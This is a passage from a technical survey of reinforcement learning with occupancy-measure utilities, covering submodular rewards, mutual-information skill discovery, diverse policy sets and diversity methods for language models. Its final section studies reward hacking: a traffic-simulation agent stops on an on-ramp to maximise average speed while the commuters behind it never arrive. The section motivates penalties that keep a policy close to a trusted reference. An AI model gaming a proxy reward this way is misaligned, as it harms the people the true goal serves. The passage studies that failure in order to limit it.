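| Supermodular curvature | Guaranteed share, supermodular reward | Limit for mixed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 27% | 70% |
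| 0.4 | none | 60% |

In tests on a grid of 400 states, the method clearly beat the additive reward on all three tasks. When the agent had to choose measurement points for estimating an unknown function, it came close to the optimum and performed about as well as SubPO. It also did well on the other two tasks, where the curvature was 1 and the theorems give no performance guarantee.

### Teams, pruning and nearly submodular goals

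Curvature is a poor measure for teams. If other drones at neighbouring junctions already watch every road that a drone can see, that drone adds nothing, so $c=1$. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards*, Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour (2026) therefore measure only how much a current gain can be reduced by visits made more than $m$ steps ago. In their traffic example, watching a road uses up its value, and a fraction $1-e^{-\beta\ell}$ of that value returns after $\ell$ steps, so the new curvature is $c_m=e^{-\beta(m+1)}$.

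Their algorithm plans for one drone at a time, and each policy depends on that drone's last $m+1$ positions. Up to estimation error, the team achieves at least

$$\frac{1-c_m}{2-c_m}$$

of the optimum. With $\beta=0.5$ this is 28% for $m=0$ and 46% for $m=3$, and it can't exceed one half. Longer memory makes planning exponentially more expensive. The method also requires known transition probabilities and drones whose movements don't affect one another. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (2026) proves an approximation factor of one half for teams that estimate the transitions from data.

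Anand, Banerjee and Ali (2025), in *Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph*, try to reduce the computation SubPO needs by discarding redundant states from each run before computing the gradient. Their algorithm keeps a random sample of states, scores each remaining state by how much it could add to a sampled state, minus how much that sampled state adds to all the others, and drops the 65% with the lowest scores. It repeats this until few states remain. For a run of 700 states, it keeps roughly a quarter.

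The pruned method scored higher than SubPO on four discrete tasks, with 129.8 against 119.3 on one and 237.8 against 171.2 on another. The other two don't test submodularity, because their reward is a plain sum of fixed state values. For the four-legged robot, the difference was under 1% (2,636 units of area against 2,612). Anand and colleagues didn't test the method's main purpose, because they compared rewards and training losses rather than running times. Their conclusion mentions a constant-factor guarantee, but the theorem they prove about approximation is a hardness result.

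A designer has to know that the goal is submodular before using any of these methods, and Dutta and colleagues consider establishing this the harder task. In control theory, researchers believed that the average energy needed to steer a system was supermodular in the set of actuators until a counterexample appeared in 2018. Some goals are only approximately submodular. If the separate gains of several elements always add up to at least a fraction $\rho$ of their joint gain, the greedy method still achieves $1-e^{-\rho}$ of the optimum when it can choose any $k$ elements.

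### Utilities that are not concave in the occupancy measure

A function of the expected occupancy measure can also fail to be concave. One case is $F(d)=\sum_s d(s)^2$, which rewards concentration, like the utility of the crowd that preferred company. In the two-room example,

$$F=0.01+0.81\,\big(p^2+(1-p)^2\big),$$

which is 0.82 if the agent always goes to the same room and only 0.415 at $p=\tfrac12$. (Mutual information, which some methods for discovering skills maximise, is also convex.)

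The game with a changing reward still gives some information here. Zahavy and colleagues point out that the Fenchel conjugate is convex whatever the original function is, so the players can solve the game as before. For each reward $r$, take the lowest plane $r\cdot d+b_r$ that is nowhere below $F$. The best return under $r$, plus $b_r$, is an upper bound on the utility of every policy, and the reward player looks for the lowest such bound. The average occupancy measure $\bar d$ of the policy player gives a lower bound:

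$$F(\bar d)\ \le\ \max_d F(d)\ \le\ \text{value of the game}.$$

The two bounds are equal when $F$ is concave, because a tangent plane touches $F$ at the optimum. If $F$ isn't concave, the game in effect replaces it with its concave envelope, the lowest concave function that is never below $F$, and a gap can remain between the bounds.

In the two-room example, suppose the planes must lie above $F$ for every distribution over the three states. $F$ equals 1 whenever all the weight is on one state, so a plane must be at least 1 at those three points and therefore everywhere between them. The lowest upper bound is 1, given by the same reward in every state. Every policy is a best response to that reward, so the average may well have $p=\tfrac12$. The bounds are then 0.415 and 1, while the true maximum is 0.82, and more rounds need not bring the bounds closer together.

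The upper bound would be exact if the planes only had to lie above $F$ on the occupancy polytope. But finding the lowest such horizontal plane means maximizing $F$, which is the original problem. Even then, averaging could produce a bad policy, because "always left" and "always right" are both optimal but their equal mixture is the worst policy.

If $F$ is convex, some deterministic policy is optimal, because a convex function attains its maximum over a polytope at a corner. Finding the right corner can still be NP-hard. Suppose the agent starts in one of $n$ states with equal probability, stays there, and takes action 1 with probability $x_i$ in state $i$. If $F$ is the sum of $(x_i-x_j)^2$ over certain pairs of states, maximising it means splitting the states into two groups that separate as many of those pairs as possible, which is the NP-hard max-cut problem.

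Policy gradient methods need only the shadow reward, so they run unchanged on nonconcave utilities. However, Zhang and colleagues' proof that these methods have no bad local optima requires $F$ to be concave, so Barakat and colleagues prove global optimality only for concave utilities. For nonconcave ones, they guarantee an approximate first-order stationary point. *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (2020) defines a first-order stationary point as a policy from which no permitted direction improves the linear approximation of the objective.

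Such a point can be a saddle, a local maximum or the minimum, as $p=\tfrac12$ is for the concentration utility. A little noise is enough to escape that minimum, but not a local maximum. Suppose the right room counts double, so that $F=d(\text{left})^2+2\,d(\text{right})^2$. Always going right gives a utility of 1.62, and always going left gives 0.81. At $p=0.7$ the shadow reward is 1.26 in the left room and 1.08 in the right, so the agent goes left more often, which raises the left room's reward further. From any $p$ above $\tfrac23$, gradient ascent with small steps leads to "always left". If the right room counts 100 times as much as the left, "always left" is still a local maximum, but it gives only 1% of the best utility.

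## What does mutual-information skill discovery optimise?

Mutual-information skill discovery, a popular family of methods, deliberately maximises a convex function of occupancy measures, the kind of utility that rewards concentration. In unsupervised skill discovery, an agent practises without reward so that it can learn later tasks faster. A skill is a policy $\pi(a|s,z)$ indexed by a label $z$, which the agent draws at the start of a run and keeps until the end. The usual aim is for different labels to lead the agent to different states.

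### The objective and its reward

Let $d_z$ be the state occupancy of skill $z$, $p(z)$ the probability of its label, and $\bar d=\sum_z p(z)\,d_z$ the average. The mutual information between states and labels is

$$I(S;Z)=\sum_z p(z)\,\mathrm{KL}(d_z\,\|\,\bar d)=H(\bar d)-\sum_z p(z)\,H(d_z).$$

Mutual information measures how much one visited state reveals about the skill label. In the two-room example, the equally likely skills "left" and "right" give 0.949 − 0.325 = 0.624 nats, which equals the divergence term for two parallel agents. This is less than $\log 2$, about 0.693, because the start state reveals nothing about the label.

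By Bayes' rule, $d_z(s)/\bar d(s)=p(z|s)/p(z)$. The mutual information is therefore the average of

$$r_z(s)=\log p(z|s)-\log p(z),$$

and an agent can use this as its reward. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, built their method DIAYN on it. Since $p(z|s)$ is unknown, they train a neural network, the discriminator, to predict the label from the state. Using its prediction $q(z|s)$ in the reward gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the bound is exact when the prediction is.

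This reward is also the shadow reward. Differentiating $I(S;Z)$ with respect to $d_z(s)$ gives $p(z)\,r_z(s)$, because the other terms cancel.

Suppose skill 1 goes left 60% of the time and skill 2 goes left 40% of the time. Skill 1 then gets a reward of 0.18 per step in the left room and −0.22 in the right, so it learns to go left more often. Its reward on the left rises to 0.69 as the skills separate, whereas the shadow reward for entropy shrinks as the agent follows it.

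In skill discovery the agent makes the discriminator's task easier, whereas in adversarial imitation it tries to fool the discriminator. Both players maximise because the objective is convex, and a convex function is the maximum of its tangents. If each player solves its own problem exactly, the mutual information never falls from one round to the next. Averaging over rounds could ruin the result, as it could for the concentration utility. Zahavy and colleagues include skill discovery in their catalogue of convex problems but note that its cost is concave.

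The discriminator can also keep the agent from increasing the mutual information. Suppose there are three rooms and three equally likely skills, with skill 1 in room 1 and skills 2 and 3 in room 2. No skill has visited room 3. If the discriminator assigns the three skills equal probability there, the reward in room 3 is 0. The reward in room 2 is 0.41, so skill 3 stays, even though moving it to room 3 would raise the mutual information from 0.573 to 0.989.

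DIAYN adds a small reward for random actions, partly to prevent this. It also keeps the labels equally likely, whereas an earlier method learned their probabilities. In a test on a simulated cheetah, that method soon used only a handful of skills, because the most distinct ones got the most practice. With DIAYN, simulated robots learned to run, hop and flip without a task reward. Starting from the best skill also sped up learning on three benchmark tasks, not counting the steps spent on pretraining.

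### Why skills end up at corners

For fixed label probabilities, mutual information is a convex function of the skills' occupancy measures, so some optimal set of skills lies at the vertices of the polytope. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, prove the stronger result that every skill in an optimal set must be at a vertex. If a skill's occupancy is a mixture of two others, replacing it with those two and dividing its probability between them keeps the average $\bar d$ the same but lowers the skills' average entropy, so the mutual information rises.

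This argument holds only when there are spare labels. With three rooms and only two labels, one skill can take room 1 and the other can split its runs between rooms 2 and 3 in any proportion without changing the mutual information, which stays at 0.624. This is also why DIAYN's optimum in a grid world can have each skill spread evenly over its own region.

Their model avoids the shortage by giving every possible policy its own label and optimising only the probabilities of the labels. Mutual information is concave in those probabilities, so this problem has no bad local optima, but the list of policies is enormous. Practical methods instead use a few labels and optimise the policies, in which mutual information is not concave. The theorems therefore describe the best possible solution, which training may not find.

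### The central distribution

At the optimum, all skills with positive probability are equally far from their average in KL divergence, and no other policy is farther away. Otherwise, shifting probability towards a more distant policy would raise the mutual information. This leads to a classical identity from information theory:

$$\max_{p(z)} I(S;Z)=\min_\rho\max_z\ \mathrm{KL}(d_z\,\|\,\rho).$$

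For any distribution $\rho$, the average divergence of the skills from $\rho$ equals $I(S;Z)+\mathrm{KL}(\bar d\,\|\,\rho)$. The largest divergence of any policy from $\rho$ is therefore at least $I(S;Z)$, with equality when $\rho$ is the average of the optimal skills. So maximising $I(S;Z)$ places the skills' average at the centre of the polytope, where the divergence of the farthest policy is as small as possible.

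In the two-room example the centre is $p=\tfrac12$, and both ends are 0.624 away. From $p=0.6$, the policy "always right" is 0.825 away.

The centre need not have the highest entropy. Suppose the left room shows one of ten images at random at every step, and the image is part of the state. An agent maximising entropy would go left 91% of the time, but the centre still gives the left room probability one half because the image adds no information about the label.

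### How many skills, and which ones are missing?

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that at most $|S|$ distinct skills have positive probability, where $|S|$ is the number of states. The centre has $|S|-1$ free coordinates, and the common distance is one more unknown. Each skill adds one equation, so $|S|$ skills determine both. A further vertex would lie at the same distance only by coincidence, which the theorem assumes does not occur.

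Symmetric environments violate this assumption. Suppose an agent passes through ten stages, choosing the left or right room at each, and then stays in the last room. There are 21 states and 1,024 routes. Each route is a vertex, and all the routes are equally far from the centre. Making every route an equally likely skill maximises the mutual information, but so does using only "always left" and "always right".

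The two-skill solution leaves out 1,022 routes, each the best policy for some reward. In general, the polytope can have as many as $|A|^{|S|}$ vertices, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, so a set of $|S|$ skills can't include the best policy for every task. More labels don't help once the objective has reached its maximum. Replacing states with state-action pairs in the objective may not help either. In one three-state example, both versions found three of the six vertices.

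These results concern rewards that depend only on the state. If an agent alternates between two states whatever it does, every policy has the same state occupancy and the mutual information is zero, even though a later task might reward a particular action. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest adding the previous action to the state. The occupancy then reflects the agent's actions, but this multiplies the number of states.

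### In what sense is the average a good start?

Their main theorem concerns an agent that starts from a distribution $\rho$, learns of a reward $r$, and moves to a new occupancy measure $d$. It pays for any return it still falls short of, and for the distance it has moved:

$$C(\rho,r)=\min_d\Big[\max_{d'}\,r\cdot d'-r\cdot d+\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,\rho)\Big].$$

The average of the mutual-information skills is the starting point with the lowest worst-case cost over all rewards, and that cost equals the maximum mutual information. In the two-room example, the worst-case cost is 0.624 when starting from $p=\tfrac12$, but infinite when starting from "always left", because any policy that sometimes goes right has infinite divergence from "always left".

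The published proof has a gap because it chooses $d$ from all distributions, including those that no policy can produce, but the theorem still holds. Moving all the way to the distribution $d'$ of the task's best policy is always possible and incurs a penalty of $\mathrm{KL}(d'\,\|\,\rho)$, so the total penalty never exceeds the largest such divergence from $\rho$. Allowing impossible distributions can only lower the total penalty, and even then it reaches that divergence under the reward $\log(d'/\rho)$ (in the limit, if $d'$ misses some states). These upper and lower bounds are equal, so the true penalty is the largest divergence.

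The assumed measure of learning effort is harder to defend, because it depends only on how far the state distribution moves, not on how many samples the agent needs to find the new policy. In the ten-stage environment, an equal mixture of "always left" and "always right" visits every room as often as an agent that chooses at random at each stage, so the two starting points are equal under the theorem. But if the new task requires an alternating route, the random agent already tries it occasionally, while the mixture never switches sides. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their model of adaptation is idealised.

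Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Task Adaptation from Skills*, object that most practical methods start from one of the skills, not from the average. They therefore measure the worst-case distance, over tasks, from a task's best policy to the nearest learned skill. Maximising mutual information doesn't reliably make this distance small. In their example, five vertices are equally far from the centre, and two sets of three skills both maximise the objective, although one set contains two nearly identical skills. They propose an additional measure, LSEPIN, that favours the more varied set, and relate higher LSEPIN to a lower worst-case distance.

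They also replace KL divergence with Wasserstein distance. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) describes this distance as the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, counting both how much probability must move and how far. It stays informative when two distributions don't overlap. One of the resulting objectives, WSEP, can discover more vertices than mutual information, and another algorithm, PWSEP, can in theory find them all. In the ten-stage environment, finding them all would mean learning 1,024 skills.

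### Distinguishable but not far apart

KL divergence does not depend on the distance between states. In a corridor, a skill that takes one step left and a skill that takes one step right are as easy to tell apart as two that walk ten steps each way. Skills can therefore be distinct while staying near the start. *Wasserstein Distance Maximizing Intrinsic Control* (2021) tried to solve this problem by rewarding each skill for moving its visits away from the starting distribution.

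Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, measure distance by the smallest number of steps between two states, which makes sense even when the states are camera images. They derive their method as follows:

1. Replace the KL divergence in mutual information with a Wasserstein distance, and apply it to the last state of a run.
2. Rewrite that distance as a maximum over scoring functions that can't change faster than the distance between states.
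3. Restrict the score to $\phi(s)\cdot z$, where a neural network $\phi$ maps each state to a vector and the label $z$ is a direction.
4. Split the score of the last state into one contribution per step.

The reward is then

$$r(s,z,s')=\big(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\big)\cdot z,\qquad \|\phi(s')-\phi(s)\|\le1\ \text{ for neighbouring states.}$$

If $\phi$ is the position in the corridor, a skill earns 10 for ten steps in the right direction and 1 for one step. The objective is still a maximum of linear functions of where the skills end up, so it is convex, and the concave theory doesn't apply either.

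Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated tasks. Only METRA learned to move around in the two tasks where the robots, one four-legged and one humanoid, saw only images, and the floors in those tasks were coloured so that the images revealed the robot's position. METRA's skills also gave the best or nearly the best results when a second policy learned to combine them for new tasks. One limitation is that distances between the vectors are symmetric, while returning to a state can take much longer than leaving it.

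### Does METRA maximise mutual information after all?

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, argue that mutual information explains most of METRA's success. They first note that in practice METRA enforces its limit on step length with a single multiplier for all transitions, which limits only the average squared length. After training on a simulated four-legged robot, that average was 0.9884, but some individual transitions exceeded 1, so the condition that justifies the Wasserstein interpretation didn't hold.

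Writing $u=\phi(s')-\phi(s)$, they compare METRA's training of $\phi$ with a standard lower bound on the mutual information between transitions and labels:

$$I(S,S';Z)\ \ge\ \mathbb E[u\cdot z]-\mathbb E\big[\log\mathbb E_{z'}e^{u\cdot z'}\big],$$

where $z'$ is a label drawn independently of the transition. For short steps in $D$ dimensions, the logarithm is about $\|u\|^2/(2D)$. This has the same form as METRA's penalty, although the two match only for one value of the multiplier. With two dimensions the predicted slope is 0.25, and the measured slope was 0.2309. Training $\phi$ on the bound itself worked as well as METRA's own objective.

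METRA's policy reward, however, is $u\cdot z$ without the second term of the bound. With labels $+1$ and $-1$ and a step of length $u$ in the correct direction, the full bound gives 0.57 for $u=1$ and 0.69 for $u=10$, and it can't exceed $\log 2$. METRA's reward gives 1 and 10. Leaving out the second term therefore lets the reward keep growing with distance. When Zheng and colleagues put the term back, their agent failed to discover skills.

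They interpret the shortened reward as a lower bound on $I(S,S';Z)-I(S,S';u)$, but this seems wrong. If each run is one step of length 1 in the label's direction, the average reward is 1, but both mutual informations are $\log 2$, so their difference is zero. It does follow that the average reward is at most the mutual information plus the average of the omitted term. Their analysis therefore supports a mutual-information account of how METRA learns $\phi$, but not of how it trains the policy.

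Their algorithm, contrastive successor features (CSF), trains $\phi$ on the bound and keeps METRA's reward for the policy. Since that reward is linear in $z$, the agent can learn successor features (the expected discounted sum of the vectors $u$) and multiply them by any label $z$ to get an action's value. Over ten random seeds, CSF matched the best earlier methods in state coverage on four of six tasks. It explored better than METRA on a robot-arm task and worse on the four-legged robot with camera images. It was also somewhat worse at reaching goals on three tasks.

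CSF also needs some tuning. It multiplies the second term of the bound by 5 when training $\phi$, and coverage was worse with a factor of 1, which gives the standard bound. Replacing the inner-product score with another form ruined performance. The evidence shows that an explicit Wasserstein constraint is unnecessary, but that plain mutual information is not enough.

### What later methods add

*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) still uses mutual information, written as $H(S)-H(S|Z)$ so that the agent explicitly increases the entropy of the states it visits. The quantity is the same as before, but estimating $H(S)$ directly can reward new states that a discriminator-based approximation would not.

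*Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) points out that METRA's distance objective favours skills that move as fast as possible, which may be undesirable on a real robot, and combines it with another objective. METRA's rewards also add up to the difference between the vectors for the last and first states, so a repeated movement that returns to the same state receives zero total reward. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) instead combines DIAYN's objective with imitation of recorded motions.

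Other methods use mutual information mainly to keep behaviours separate and rely on something else to make them useful. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) notes that small but easily detected differences between behaviours can satisfy the objective, and uses competitive games to guide the agent towards useful movements. *UpSkill* (2026) applies mutual information to language models, using labels that lead to different answers. It adds a reward for correct answers and relates the objective to pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds.

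## How are several policies trained to visit different states?

Maximizing mutual information trains policies to differ, but it does not train them to do a task well. Often a designer has a task and wants several good ways of doing it. If a broken motor makes one gait fail, a robot that has learned several can try another. Similarly, a team of chess players may find a move that a single player overlooks.

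### From occupancy measures to short vectors

The objective is now a function $F(d_1,\dots,d_n)$ of several occupancy measures at once, such as the sum of the distances between them. In a large environment each $d_i$ has far too many entries to compare, so the designer chooses a short vector of features $\phi(s,a)$, for example the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. The successor features of policy $i$ are the discounted average of that vector along its path:

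$$\psi_i=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\sum_{s,a}d_i(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

The vector $\psi_i$ is linear in $d_i$, and the return under any reward of the form $w\cdot\phi(s,a)$ is $w\cdot\psi_i$. If there is one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, then $\psi_i$ is the state occupancy.

Policies that visit different states can have the same successor features. Suppose a robot has two features, which record whether its left and right feet are off the ground. Walking, which lifts the feet in turn, and hopping on both feet can each give $\psi=(0.5,\,0.5)$, so an algorithm that compares successor features treats them as the same behaviour.

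### Preparing for the worst reward

Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*, did not ask for diversity directly. Their agent prepares $n$ policies, then learns the reward weights $w$ and uses whichever policy is best for them. The set should do as well as possible against the worst weights of length at most 1:

$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n}\ \min_{\|w\|\le1}\ \max_i\ w\cdot\psi_i.$$

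The algorithm starts with a policy that is optimal for a random reward, then repeats three steps:

1. Find the weights under which the best policy in the current set does worst. This is a small convex problem.
2. Train a new policy for that reward by ordinary reinforcement learning.
3. Add the policy to the set if it beats all the others under that reward. Otherwise stop.

In the two-room example, with one feature per state, suppose the first policy always goes left. Its successor features are $(0.1,\,0.9,\,0)$. The worst reward points in the opposite direction, and the return is −0.906. The best response to this reward is to go right. With both policies in the set, the worst reward penalises the two rooms equally, and the return is −0.644. No other policy does better under that reward, so the algorithm stops.

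Zahavy and colleagues prove that each added policy raises the worst-case return, and that when the algorithm stops, adding any one policy would not raise it further. If the successor features are nonnegative and sum to 1, as they do here, the worst-case return of a set can't exceed $-1/\sqrt m$ for $m$ features. For three states this bound is −0.577, which the example can't reach because the start state always has a share of 0.1.

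A test in a grid with several kinds of item used 500 random rewards instead of the worst-case reward. The method needed two policies to reach an average return of 0.07, while training on random rewards or on one feature at a time needed four. To reach 0.1, the method needed four policies, while the other two approaches needed seven and nine. With simulated bodies and no task, the method found ways of moving and some poses that resemble yoga.

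*Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that the algorithm is a form of Frank-Wolfe that looks for the mixture of policies whose successor features have the smallest length. This improves the guarantee, since the set now comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum after about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ iterations. The paper also exposes a weakness in the worst-case objective, which misses much of what makes a set useful. A single stochastic policy can have the same successor features as the best mixture. In the two-room example, the policy with $p=\tfrac12$ also has a worst-case return of −0.644, so it solves the problem alone. But if the reward is 1 in the left room, that policy has a return of 0.45, while the set of two has a return of 0.9.

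### Different, but nearly optimal

The same paper proposes making diversity the objective and task performance a constraint. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) develops this into a method that trains all the policies together. It maximises

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^n\min_{j\ne i}\|\psi_i-\psi_j\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad r\cdot d_i\ \ge\ \alpha v^*\ \text{ for every } i,$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $v^*$ is the best achievable return and $\alpha$ is a share such as 0.9. Each policy counts by its distance from its nearest neighbour.

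The diversity reward comes from the chain rule. Hold the other policies fixed and let $j$ be the nearest neighbour of $i$. The derivative of $\tfrac12\|\psi_i-\psi_j\|^2$ with respect to $\psi_i$ is $\psi_i-\psi_j$, and the derivative of $\psi_i$ with respect to $d_i(s,a)$ is $\phi(s,a)$. So

$$r_i^{\text{div}}(s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot(\psi_i-\psi_j).$$

This is a shadow reward that pays policy $i$ for whatever it already does more than its neighbour.

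The first policy maximises only the task reward, and its return serves as the estimate of $v^*$. Every other policy has its own multiplier $\lambda_i$ and receives

$$\sigma(\lambda_i)\,r+\big(1-\sigma(\lambda_i)\big)\,r_i^{\text{div}},$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the multiplier into the range from 0 to 1. As in the game for constrained problems, $\lambda_i$ rises while the policy's return is below $\alpha v^*$ and falls while it is above. The rule presupposes positive returns, as *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) notes. If the best return were −100, then 90% of it would be −90, which no policy could reach.

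Here is one step for three policies of the legged robot:

| Policy | Left foot up | Right foot up | Nearest | Distance | Diversity reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.3 | not used |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 when the left foot is up |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 when the right foot is up |

The objective is $\tfrac12(0.09+0.09+0.16)=0.17$. If an update moves policy 2 to $(0.6,\,0.2)$ and policy 3 to $(0.5,\,0.7)$, the objective rises to 0.29. Suppose policy 2 now earns 95% of the first policy's return and policy 3 earns 85%. With $\alpha=0.9$, policy 2 continues to move away, while training shifts policy 3 toward the task.

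A variant lets the designer choose how far apart the policies should be. It multiplies the diversity reward by $1-(\ell_i/\ell_0)^3$, where $\ell_i$ is the distance from policy $i$ to its nearest neighbour and $\ell_0$ is the target distance. With $\ell_0=0.4$, the reward for policy 2 in the table falls from 0.3 to 0.17, and the reward for policy 3 is zero because that policy is at the target distance. If a policy is farther than $\ell_0$ from its nearest neighbour, the reward changes sign and pulls the policy back towards that neighbour.

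### What the reward leaves out

The squared distance to one fixed policy is convex, but the smallest of several such distances is in general neither convex nor concave. The guarantees for concave utilities therefore don't apply, and training may stop at a poor set of policies.

The diversity reward is also only part of the gradient. Policy 2 is the nearest neighbour of both other policies in the table, so changing it also changes their nearest-neighbour distances. Under the full gradient, policy 2 would receive a reward of 0.6 for lifting the left foot and −0.4 for lifting the right.

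The omission can actually help. Take three policies with one feature between 0 and 1, two of them fixed at the ends and the third at $b\le\tfrac12$. The objective is $\tfrac12\big(2b^2+(1-b)^2\big)$:

| Position of the third policy | Objective |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 0.360 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 |

A set with two identical policies has the highest value. Starting from 0.2, the full gradient leads to that set, while the simpler reward moves the third policy to the middle, which a designer would presumably want. So the method gets good results partly because it doesn't quite maximise its stated objective.

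### Walking robots

Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues ran experiments that added policies one at a time. A two-legged walker trained to stand learned to stand on both legs, on either leg and with its legs spread. A simulated dog learned to stand on three legs, and the leg it raised varied between policies. Without a diversity reward, it always stood on four. All but one of the walker's policies kept at least 90% of the best return. When the researchers used the worst-case reward as the source of diversity, new behaviours stopped appearing after about three policies. They judged diversity only by looking at the movements, because the field has no agreed measure of it.

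*Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* provides a more practical test, in which the researchers damaged or altered the robot's body after training and let the agent choose a policy from its set. Having a set helped little when the changes were small, but it achieved roughly 1.5 to 2 times the return of a single policy when they were large. However, an earlier method based on a discriminator did about as well once tuned, so the experiment is stronger evidence for having a diverse set than for DOMiNO's way of measuring diversity.

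All these results depend on the features. Joint positions and speeds suit gaits, but their scale matters, because multiplying one feature by ten multiplies its contribution to the squared distance by a hundred. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) proves that a set of independent policies can be enough for high performance on all later tasks, but it assumes someone has already supplied independent features. *AutoQD* (2025) tries to avoid hand-made descriptions by starting from the occupancy measure. *Dual-Force* (2025) optimises diversity across several occupancy measures using only stored data.

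### A team of chess players

*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) applied the attraction-repulsion reward to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. One neural network represents ten players, each with its own label. The features are the positions of the pieces and the castling rights, so a player is rewarded for placing its pieces differently from its nearest teammate. Player 0 is rewarded only for winning. The others are rewarded for both winning and diversity, combined with a fixed weight rather than a multiplier, so none is guaranteed to keep a set share of the best playing strength.

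The players developed different styles. One, for instance, tended to place its king's bishop on the long diagonal. When each player searched 400 continuations, as in training, the team chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position across 3,233 openings. With 100,000 continuations, the average fell to 1.65.

The team then played ordinary AlphaZero from 74 openings, each chosen to favour one side:

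| Who plays for the team | Score | Elo advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Player 0 | 54.25% | 29.6 |
| Player selected for each opening | 57.18% | 50.3 |
| Best player for each opening, known in hindsight | 58.6% | 60.3 |

Elo is the usual rating scale for chess players. Player 0's advantage suggests that training among varied teammates helps even a player with no diversity reward. The second row is harder to interpret, because the researchers selected the player by its results in other games from the same opening. The row shows that the players specialise, but a team facing an unfamiliar opening would not have those results to guide its choice of player.

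For puzzles, the team selects a player using its search statistics, without seeing the solution. In the largest runs, it solved about 9% more puzzles than player 0 on one difficult collection, but gained little or nothing on the other four. Because a team uses more computation than one player, the researchers also let the best player repeat its search with different random seeds. The diverse team still solved more puzzles.

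Diversity was much less effective than practice on the test positions. In a smaller configuration, ordinary AlphaZero solved 3.64% of a set of positions designed to confuse computers, but it solved 96.23% when it could start its practice games from those positions, without being shown the solutions. A diverse team is a way to prepare for positions that nobody can specify in advance.

### Sets of answers from a language model

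Reinforcement learning often makes a language model give nearly the same answer every time. Several methods now reward differences between answers, so their objectives depend on the distribution of outputs rather than on each output alone.

The method closest to DOMiNO is MoDA, from *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026). One model answers each prompt in six numbered roles. Each answer earns a diversity reward of (1 − s)/2, where s is the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the nearest other answer. It gets this reward only if its quality passes a threshold based on five answers from the original model. Further penalties discourage the model from raising its diversity reward by switching languages or writing at length. Asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different ones, up from 18. Its average score on general tests rose by 10.3 percentage points.

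MoDA compares individual answers, whereas DOMiNO compares averages. If two roles each choose between "navy" and "teal" by a coin flip, their distributions are identical, so DOMiNO's distance is zero. But their answers differ half the time, so MoDA still rewards them.

Other methods score answers in different ways:

- *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) groups answers by meaning with a learned classifier and multiplies diversity by quality.
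- *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a whole set of attempts one score for success and diversity, so an unsuccessful but unusual attempt can share the credit. *Poly-EPO* (2026) uses this idea to train models that reason.
- *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) splits the reward into components and trains a model to give sets of answers that suit different weightings. This resembles the worst-case policy sets, except that the weights are random.

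A larger distance does not always mean a more useful difference. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) studied groups of language models whose conversations drift towards similar content. The researchers rewarded each response for differing in meaning from the recent conversation, the start of the conversation and the other models' responses. Measured diversity rose substantially, but the models still did not reliably explore a broad range of ideas over long conversations.

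## Can a penalty on the occupancy measure limit reward hacking?

Diversity methods increase the distance between policies' occupancy measures. Penalizing the same kind of distance can instead keep a new policy close to one that people already trust, which may limit reward hacking. In reward hacking, an agent earns more of the training reward (the proxy) but does worse by the designer's real standard (the true reward). *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies a traffic simulation in which the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles and the true goal is short commutes. The trained car stops permanently on the on-ramp, so highway traffic flows freely but the drivers behind the car never arrive.

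Human drivers almost never do this. For ordinary driving, average speed is a good guide to commute times, and it fails only in states that ordinary drivers rarely reach. A designer can therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the occupancy measure $d_{\text{ref}}$ of a trusted reference policy. With proxy reward $\tilde R$, the objective is

$$F(d)=\tilde R\cdot d-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(d\,\|\,d_{\text{ref}})},\qquad \chi^2(d\,\|\,d_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(d(s,a)-d_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)^2}{d_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}.$$

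The square root of this chi-squared divergence is the length of $d-d_{\text{ref}}$, with differences in rarely visited states weighted more heavily. Any such length is convex, so $F$ is concave.

In the two-room example, suppose the reference policy has $p=\tfrac12$ and the proxy pays 1 per step in the left room. Then

$$F=0.9\,p-1.90\,\lambda\,\big|p-\tfrac12\big|.$$

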